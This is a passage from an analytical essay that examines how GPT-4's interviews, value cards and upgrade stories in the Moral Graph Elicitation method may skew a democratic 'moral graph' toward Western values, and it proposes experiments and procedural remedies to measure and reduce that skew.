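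| What became clear | Curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone | Curiosity starts things, but people grow by finishing them |
| One changed policy | Strategies for instilling discipline become ways to guide people toward their passions | Guiding people toward their passions now includes helping them practise on dull days |
| Story | The narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, with no need for force. | The narrator buys a telescope after a chat with a friend and gives up within a month. The friend, who records the sky every night, is getting good at it. The narrator starts a nightly log and sticks with a hobby for the first time. |

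The reverse story seems about as plausible as the original, and it may fit the question better, because a boy who spends all his time at his computer already has something that interests him. GPT-4's story doesn't mention a child or homework, so a participant could agree that the narrator became wiser without considering the parent's problem.

In both versions, the writer invents the evidence. GPT-4 made up the detail that routines exhausted the narrator. A participant who answers yes may be right about that narrator, but MGE records the answer as a judgement about the two values whenever "motivation is an issue".

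GPT-4's story makes personal growth the shared purpose of discipline and curiosity, but neither card mentions personal growth, though the discipline card does mention a sense of achievement. A parent might value discipline because a child owes some effort to the family that pays for his schooling. If GPT-4 had used that as the shared purpose, curiosity would have been much harder to present as the wiser value. Treating discipline as a means to personal growth fits the lean toward self-expression that Tao and colleagues found in GPT-4's survey answers. This is only one story, though, and many of the Americans who voted on it might have preferred curiosity anyway.

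### The winner among the religious values

Personal growth appears again in the part of the graph about religion. The winning card there, Faith-anchored personal growth, stresses the user's own conscience and ranks above the Christian participant's card, Religious Adherence. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that winning values are less ideological, but they don't print the story or stories that connected the two cards.

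MGE defines the arrow to mean that someone who has learned to choose by the winning card no longer needs Religious Adherence. Some believers would accept this, because they think religious rules exist to bring people closer to God. But someone who obeys a command because God gave it can't let conscience replace obedience, so for that person the move would be a shift in focus, which the stories are supposed to exclude. The steps in the paper don't let GPT-4 mark two values as sharing no purpose, so the earlier grouping prompt has to keep such pairs out.

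The Christian participant's own history is nearly the reverse story, since she came to rely on the Bible after a time of putting herself first. With a little editing, it could become an upgrade story that ends at Religious Adherence. Using real stories from participants' chats, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest, would stop GPT-4 from inventing the plot, but someone would still have to choose whose story to show.

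### What happens if GPT-4 writes only one direction?

Suppose 60% of people accept any well-told story about a change of values, whichever way it goes. The graph then depends on which stories GPT-4 writes, even though the participants' views stay the same. If it writes only a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, the graph gains an arrow to curiosity. If it writes only the reverse, the arrow points to discipline. If it writes both, the graph gains both arrows, which form a cycle where each value is marked as wiser than the other.

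Chance also matters when there are few voters. If each story gets 15 votes, which is about the highest average the trial's arrows could have had, a story that 60% of people would accept wins a majority about 79% of the time. If both stories are offered, the pair would get arrows in both directions about 62% of the time. About 34% of the time, only one story would pass, and the graph would show a one-way arrow whose direction was due to chance.

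The stricter rule that the Meaning Alignment Institute describes would filter out many of these arrows. Participants choose from four answers, one of which is that the change was a decrease in wisdom, so they can vote for the opposite direction even if GPT-4 never wrote that story. If the other 40% chose this answer, the institute would presumably discard the arrow. The rule would help much less if 90% of people accepted any good story.

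Neither account of the trial states whether GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions for the same pair of values. Klingefjord and colleagues write only that the stories move from one value to another, and refer readers to a public code file for the prompts. The institute mentions removing two "bidirectional" arrows because of disagreement about which value was wiser. Participants may have seen stories in both directions, or they may have given opposite answers to the same story.

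### What does a graph with one small cycle establish?

Participants could reject any story. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the graph, which they take as a sign that the graph is coherent. If people had accepted whatever GPT-4 wrote, the arrows might have contradicted each other more often.

This defence is stronger if GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions for most pairs. Voters who accepted everything would then have produced dozens of two-way arrows, so the lack of conflict would be strong evidence that people told good changes from bad ones. If GPT-4 wrote only one direction per pair, two-way arrows could arise only from people voting against the story in front of them, and their absence is much weaker evidence.

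Longer cycles could still appear, for example if A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, but the graph had limited room for them. A graph with 85 values and 100 arrows can contain as few as 16 loops, ignoring which way the arrows point. If every loop had three values and the arrows pointed at random, a quarter of the loops, or about four, would be cycles. The graph had only one, but the difference is too small to rule out a large role for chance. The researchers also ignored the arrows in that cycle when they computed the ranking, so the final result would have had no cycles anyway.

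More importantly, a consistent bias doesn't produce cycles. If GPT-4 always wrote stories that moved from duty toward personal growth, and people always accepted them, every arrow would point the same way and the graph would have no cycles. Finding only one cycle is therefore some evidence that the votes weren't arbitrary, but it can't show that they were free of a Western skew.

Evidence about rejected stories would be more useful. The best published hint is that participants "agreed there is no 'better' option" between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. If GPT-4 wrote a story connecting those two cards, participants apparently rejected it. But Klingefjord and colleagues give no vote counts for that pair, and neither account reports how often participants answered no.

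### How one arrow changes the ranking

PageRank can spread the effect of a skewed arrow to values that weren't in the story. Suppose we add an invented card, Following a Passion, to the cards for discipline and curiosity. Suppose also that participants have good reasons for preferring it to curiosity, so that arrow is sound. The table shows the scores, calculated with the earlier formula and d = 0.85, for three ways GPT-4 could have handled discipline and curiosity.

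| Story about discipline and curiosity | Discipline | Curiosity | Following a Passion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From discipline to curiosity | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.129 |
| None | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.093 |
| From curiosity to discipline | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.071 |

Following a Passion easily ranks first and discipline ranks last when the story runs in the direction GPT-4 wrote it, but discipline ties for first when the story is reversed. The score for Following a Passion falls from 0.129 to 0.071, even though no votes about it changed, because curiosity passes on less score and now splits it between two values.

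Contexts may limit the effect of a skewed arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to find the winning values for each context, so an arrow about motivation needn't affect advice to someone in distress. But GPT-4 also writes the contexts, and broad ones would let a skewed arrow affect more of the advice.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the 2023 post that set out the design before the trial, argues for passing votes along. In its example, Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgement on the subject, it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

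In that argument, each woman compares someone else's value with one she holds herself. In the trial, participants judged fictional people who moved from one value to another. Both values were close to the participants' own, but not necessarily ones they held. Someone who ranked Carla's value above Betty's may never have lived by either, so Alice's vote could go to Carla's value because a stranger liked a story about someone adopting it.

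The design post also proposes a setting for how far a vote can travel, so that the winning values stay grounded in what people contributed. It suggests that passing votes along is fairest when the graph has no cycles. PageRank weakens a vote by 15% at each step but never stops it. A series of arrows could therefore lead from a religious duty to a value that people who hold the duty would reject, even if each step looked small. The institute recognises this danger when it discusses a future superintelligent AI adding to the graph. One of its conditions is that a series of sound upgrades doesn't lead to a "biased or bizarre moral graph".

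### Do the morals of model-written stories lean Western?

No published study appears to have compared upgrade stories for people from different countries. In the nearest evidence, Wu and Piper had models and people from 14 countries state the morals of the same novels. MGE's task is the reverse, since GPT-4 starts with the values and writes a story to connect them.

In these examples from Wu and Piper, GPT-4o's morals changed with the story, and one was far from individualist. For an Egyptian novel, GPT-4o wrote an individualist moral in Arabic, that pursuing truth and inner freedom takes courage, and nearly the same one in Czech. An Italian reader of the same plot summary wrote that life gets its meaning from one's passions. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o wrote about self-sacrifice and love in both Hungarian and Japanese, while a German and a Dutch reader wrote about fate. Wu and Piper chose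 these examples because the answers in each pair were similar, so the examples don't show how much the morals usually varied.

The overall results don't show a Western lean either. GPT-4o and Gemini overused security and benevolence, which aren't especially Western values. Language models assigned the value labels, and Wu and Piper caution that these labels aren't a ground truth, although the two labelling models agreed on 85% of them.

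The models' morals varied little across languages, which is more worrying. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o in each reader's language, its morals became even more alike. Gemini's became more varied, but still less so than people's. So translating MGE's prompts into Hausa might not lead GPT-4 to write different stories for Nigerians.

Telling the model where a participant comes from could cause the opposite problem. The stories could follow stereotypes, as the interview scripts that Wan and colleagues studied did. An upgrade story with a Chinese narrator might end in filial piety just because the model associates that value with Chinese people.

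### How easily does a good story persuade?

The readers who preferred GPT-4o's morals in Wu and Piper's study considered how well a moral fit the story, not just how wise it sounded. In more than 2,100 choices between two morals, they strongly preferred morals written for the story in front of them to morals written for a different one. They only slightly preferred morals by people from their own culture.

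If voters judge upgrade stories the same way, they would reject irrelevant ones but might accept a polished story that doesn't fit their culture. But choosing the better moral for a novel is easier than deciding whether someone became wiser, and people can like a sentence without it changing their values.

Defenders can argue that the stories are partly meant to persuade. Klingefjord and colleagues compare them to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote. A participant who has never considered curiosity as an alternative to discipline learns something from the story and may vote better. But people in a deliberation normally hear both sides. A participant who reads only the exhausted narrator's story hears the case for curiosity but doesn't hear from the parent whose son gave up every hobby he started.

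Before letting a superintelligent AI extend the graph, the Meaning Alignment Institute also requires that the AI can't make arbitrary changes of values "sound good". That condition matters for GPT-4 too, because the reverse story about discipline was easy to write, though nobody has tested whether the trial's participants would have accepted it.

A short text may have less influence than a conversation. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a fixed AI reply, which an upgrade story resembles, shifted people's priorities less than chatting did. MGE's participants had also just spent several minutes talking to GPT-4, but if the conversation's influence faded as quickly as it did in that study, it may not have affected the votes much.

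Psychologists disagree about how long such effects last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report changes that persist. The duration hardly matters for the moral graph. Participants vote as soon as they have read a story, so even an effect that lasted a few minutes could determine which way an arrow points.

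## How could the skew be measured and reduced?

To find out whether a model skews people's values, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the participants and scenarios the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test of MGE or a similar method, but other studies have tried several parts of the test.

The interview is the hardest step to test because a woman who has explained her duty toward her mother to one interviewer will explain it differently to the next. Researchers would therefore have to randomly assign similar participants to different interviewers. The later steps are easier to test, since any number of people and models can write cards from the same transcript.

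### A test that swaps the mediator

Suppose researchers recruit Nigerians and Americans and ask them MGE's questions about abortion and homework. (The question about the January 6th rioters would mean little to most Nigerians.) In each country, a third of the participants chat with a trained local interviewer, a third with an American model and a third with a Chinese model. The interviewers and models all use MGE's script, by text, with the same limit on the number of questions. The Nigerians all speak English and Hausa, and a coin toss decides which language each uses.

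| Step | What stays the same | What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Scenarios, script, mix of participants | Human or model, the model's origin, the language | Which reasons come up |
| Card | The transcript | Who writes the card | Share of stated reasons that survive; ratings by local readers |
| Merging | The set of cards | Who merges them, and in what order they arrive | Share of reasons still on the canonical cards |
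| Upgrade story | The two values and the context | Who writes the story, and its direction | Whether the upgrade survives reversal |

The human interviewers are essential because an American and a Chinese model can share a bias. People might also catch things that both models miss. *MimiTalk* reports that humans were better at exploring subtle cultural differences, while AI-led interviews showed uniform biases in line with social consensus.

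This design would need more than one model per country. Kostina and colleagues came closest to its card-writing part when they gave the same 12 Chinese interviews to four models and six experts. They ran each model with eight combinations of prompt and transcript length. Even for the three better models, scores had standard deviations of 20 to 27 points out of 100. A researcher who used one prompt per model could easily mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between cultures.

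Researchers also shouldn't tell the models where a participant lives unless they are testing the effect of that information. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, naming a country changed the models' advice even when the language stayed the same. If only the Hausa prompts mentioned Nigeria, the test couldn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country.

Researchers could use simulated participants to find flaws in the procedure before recruiting anyone. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja gave a model detailed profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, and had it play economic games such as dividing money. The model's choices broadly resembled those of real people where such data existed, but the model may have seen those data in training. The researchers say that their simulated participants should complement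 human participants rather than replace them.

Researchers who test elicitation on simulated participants know what the card should contain, because they wrote the participants' reasons. But Ivey and colleagues found that simulated participants object more openly than real ones, so these tests can't measure how much politeness distorts the record.

A smaller test could start almost at once. With the participants' permission, the Meaning Alignment Institute could send each of its American transcripts to several card writers. This would show how much a card depends on who writes it, but not whether cards lose more of what Nigerians mean than of what Americans mean.

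### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of a participant's reasons that appear on the card. Before the interview, each participant writes a few sentences about what matters in the scenario. Two readers from the participant's country list the reasons in that text and in the transcript, then check which are on the card. For example, the "Honouring a Parent" card includes all three of the woman's reasons for looking after her mother, while the "Compassionate Presence" card includes none.

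A model could score perfectly by copying down everything the participant said, so the cards need a length limit. The readers should also count reasons on the cards that the participant never gave. People sometimes abandon a slogan after thinking about it, as MGE's inventors hope they will. Asking participants a week later which reasons they still hold would help to separate these changes of mind from reasons the model left out.

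It would be good evidence of a Western skew if GPT-4's cards kept 88% of personal reasons but only 70% of duties to God, parents or community, while a local interviewer's cards kept 90% of both. A low survival rate alone wouldn't be enough. Even if religious Americans lost the same share of their duties as Nigerians, the record would still move toward WEIRD values, because it would lose more from any society where people give such reasons more often.

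Researchers would need a fairly large sample to detect a difference between countries. Suppose GPT-4 lowers the survival rate of duties from 90% to 80% in Nigeria but leaves it at 90% in the United States. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 340 duties in each of four groups (two countries, each with a human and a model). If every participant gives four duties, they would need between 85 and 340 people per group, depending on how often one person's duties survive or disappear together.

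Readers from the participant's own culture should also rate the cards, without knowing who wrote them, because counting reasons doesn't show whether they are described accurately. These readers are an imperfect baseline and will disagree with each other. Kostina and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each expert with the other five, which showed how well a human could be expected to do.

Replacing these readers with a model would be cheaper but risky. Wan and colleagues had seven models judge whether an interviewer sounded like an outsider, and one, from DeepSeek, had an agreement score of only 0.14 with two human annotators. The two models that scored advice for Jeripity Venkata's audit disagreed with each other fairly often, with a correlation of 0.58.

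To test how much the stories sway participants, researchers could write each upgrade in both directions and show every participant one version at random. An upgrade passes if most people accept it and most reject its opposite. If 70% accept the move from discipline to curiosity and only 20% accept the reverse, participants seem to prefer curiosity. If 65% accept the reverse, most of the acceptance is due to the storytelling.

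Researchers could then have GPT-4 and a local author each write stories about the same pairs. If the upgrades toward self-expression remained only with GPT-4's stories, its writing would be the likely cause.

### How small losses add up

Each step might seem accurate enough when tested alone. If the interview, the card, the merging and the stories each keep 90% of culture-specific reasons, the share that remains at the end is

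0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If the interview, card writing, merging and final ranking each keep 90% of non-personal reasons, about 656 out of 1,000 still influence the result. If each step keeps 97% of personal reasons, about 885 out of 1,000 do. A gap of 7 percentage points at each step thus becomes a gap of 23 points in the result.

This calculation assumes that every remaining reason is equally at risk at every step, but some reasons are probably more easily lost than others. If the interview removes most of those, later steps will remove fewer and the total loss will be smaller than calculated. Researchers should therefore track individual reasons from the first message to the graph as well as measuring the loss at each step.

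By the same arithmetic, perfecting card writing alone would raise the final share of reasons kept only from 66% to 73%. But if one step kept just half of the reasons and the others kept 90% each, only 36% would remain, and fixing that step would double the share.

### Telling the model where someone is from

The remedy with the most evidence is cultural prompting, or telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country. Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They then measured how far the answers were from each population's position on the map of world cultures.

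*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers also used DSPy, a program that improves the instruction automatically. A language model proposes new wordings, and DSPy keeps those that bring the answers closer to the survey for some countries. The researchers then tested those wordings on other countries. The table shows the average distances, where lower is better.

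| Model | No country named | Country named | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

When Tao and colleagues told models to answer like a person from a named country, every model's answers moved closer to that country's on average, but for some countries they moved further away. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. With GPT-4, naming the country helped for 78% of countries and territories.

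These improvements may also be specific to the survey. DSPy optimised the prompts for the same ten questions used to test them. Eren and colleagues warn that a smaller distance on the map doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave appropriately in open-ended writing or long conversations, and MGE depends on both.

Results with a different questionnaire are less encouraging. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models 24 questions about topics such as work, leisure and national pride, and compared the answers with those of people in six countries. Telling the models which country's people to answer as brought seven of them closer to those people overall, but it increased Llama 3.1's total distance by 27%. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French.

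GPT-4's results don't all fit well with the claim that it leans Western. When no country was named, its answers were closest to those of Iranians, and the United States was the only one of the six countries whose answers they didn't resemble. Tao and colleagues' map, by contrast, puts GPT-4 close to Australia and far from Jordan. If the choice of questionnaire matters this much, counting the reasons on real cards is a safer way to judge a remedy.

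Cultural prompting has a more serious drawback in an interview, because it encourages the model to guess what the participant thinks. In a country where 70% of people think divorce is wrong and 30% think it's fine, a model that writes "fine" on every card misreports 70% of people. If naming the country makes it write "wrong" on every card, the error rate falls to 30%, but the model now misreports everyone in the minority, and the graph shows a consensus that doesn't exist. Any test of cultural prompting should therefore report separate results for people whose views are unusual in their country.

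Giving a model information about the individual may be safer than giving it a nationality. Kostina and colleagues found that adding a short summary of the interviewee's background gave the best results on most measures when the models read whole interviews. But they didn't check whether the summary helped with people who were unusual for their background, and even a summary of an individual can lead a model to stereotype.

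### Instructions from anthropology

A model could also learn to interpret people more carefully without being told their culture's beliefs. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) tried this with ten people who played a role-playing game about digital privacy. The players faced dilemmas such as whether to help a concierge set up a secure password, and wrote their reasons in a diary. Afterwards they discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

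GPT-4o then used these records to write a profile of each player. Its instructions, based on anthropology, were to look for tension and ambivalence, to consider how the group affected people's decisions, and to avoid fixed labels of the form "the user is X". To test the profiles, the researchers had the model predict each player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get a discount.

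The model was right 81% of the time. With the players' records and a description of the game but no anthropology, it was right 68% of the time. With the records alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. A prediction test like this could show whether a values card captures something real.

The result is promising but weak. The 13-point gain from the anthropological instructions is 13 more correct answers out of 100, from only ten people. Any longer, more careful instructions might have produced the same gain. The study didn't compare cultures, so it can't show whether the instructions reduce a Western skew.

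The method is also labor-intensive. The game sessions took one and a half to two hours, compared with 15 minutes for MGE, and needed a researcher to run them. Participants would also find the profiles hard to check. One describes a player's moral world as a "dynamic assemblage" of emotions, social interactions, partial knowledge and technology. A more practical version for MGE might give the card writer only two or three of the instructions, such as the one to look for tension instead of assuming that a person's views are coherent.

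### Local models and more varied answers

A model's origin is a poor guide to its values, so using a model from the participant's own region won't reliably reduce the skew. In Luther and Brown's study, when no country was named, the values of DeepSeek's two models were farther from China's than from any other country's.

Kostina and colleagues' results are more mixed. Qwen, from a Chinese company, came closest to the experts who read the Chinese interviews, although it was less than half the size of the largest model. A DeepSeek model did worst, but it was the smallest and was built on Meta's Llama. All the models read English translations, so we can't tell from the study whether Qwen would have had a bigger advantage if the models had read the original Chinese.

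Tao and colleagues point out that training or adapting a model for one culture takes resources that few organisations have. This approach also does not address differences within a country, since a model built in Lagos could still misrepresent Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria.

Combining models reduces some errors. When Kostina and colleagues had three models vote on each interview, accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher than with individual models. But voting can't remove an error that most of the models share, and all four models in the study named security more often than the experts did.

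Different models may share many of the same errors. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between replies that the researchers had selected to express different values. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

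The models could express other values when asked. When the researchers sampled four separate replies from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. This rose to 60% when they asked for four replies "that represent diverse values" in a single request, and the share with at least one reply expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Asking one model for variety this way also worked better for training than collecting ordinary replies from all 21 models.

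Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons that people in the five countries made between chatbot replies. Developers can use it to train models on a wider range of preferences. But it includes nobody from China, Africa or the Middle East, and choosing between chatbot replies is different from recognising an accurate account of your own values.

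MGE could use the same technique. GPT-4 could write four deliberately different cards from each transcript, and the participant could pick one, combine several or reject them all. The main risk is that, to make the cards different, the model would invent reasons the participant never gave, and the participant might like one of them. So each line would need to cite something the participant said.

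### Changing the procedure

Some remedies give participants and readers more ways to notice a skew, or give the model fewer ways to cause one, so they don't require a better model. None of these has been tested directly in MGE.

| Change | What it could fix | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep participants' own words beside the card | Missing or invented reasons | People caught false inferences when they could see the evidence | Privacy, more to read |
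| Let participants write the card | The model's wording and emphasis | Writing assistants change people's style and opinions | Time, vague answers, an advantage for confident writers |
| Merge within each country first | The first country's wording becoming the standard | Follows from how the merging works | More values to compare |
| Write stories in both directions | One-sided persuasion | Invented examples only | Twice as many stories to vote on |
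| Use participants' real stories | Invented plots | None | Privacy, gaps, biased selection |

Keeping people's own words is probably the best first step, because it doesn't change the interview and lets anyone with access check the card against them later. But a few sentences about an abortion or a family quarrel could identify someone, so participants should be able to choose whether their quotations stay private. A quotation can also mislead if the model picks an unrepresentative one.

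If participants wrote their own cards, they wouldn't be anchored on a model's draft, but the cards would bring back the rules and slogans that MGE's interview is meant to get past. As a compromise, participants could write a first version after the interview, and the model could ask about unclear parts without rewriting them. The model could still steer people through its questions. To reduce that, it could use instructions like those Wan and colleagues tested, which tell a model to avoid assumptions about the other person's culture.

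Separate pools would keep a Nigerian card about family elders from being merged into an American one about wise people, whichever country went first. Readers who know both cultures could then decide which cards match, and a merged card could keep both wordings. Separate pools would make the graph harder to build, though. If the two countries each produced 85 values and none matched, there would be 14,365 possible pairs instead of 3,570.

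Writing a story in each direction for every arrow would halve the number of votes per story. The American trial had at most about 15 votes per arrow, so each story would get at most about 7.5. To keep the same number of votes per story, researchers would need twice as many participants or half as many comparisons. Fewer comparisons may be the better choice, since an arrow isn't very useful if telling the story the other way would flip it.

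Klingefjord and colleagues propose using real stories from participants' chats, which would at least mean that someone had lived through the change. But few of 500 participants are likely to have moved between any particular pair of values, so many pairs would have no story. Stories from Americans would also show how Americans change their minds, and a Nigerian voter might find them as foreign as stories written by GPT-4. If a model chose and shortened the stories, it could favour those that end in personal growth. Drawing at random from all the stories about a pair, including those in which someone moved the other way, would reduce that risk.
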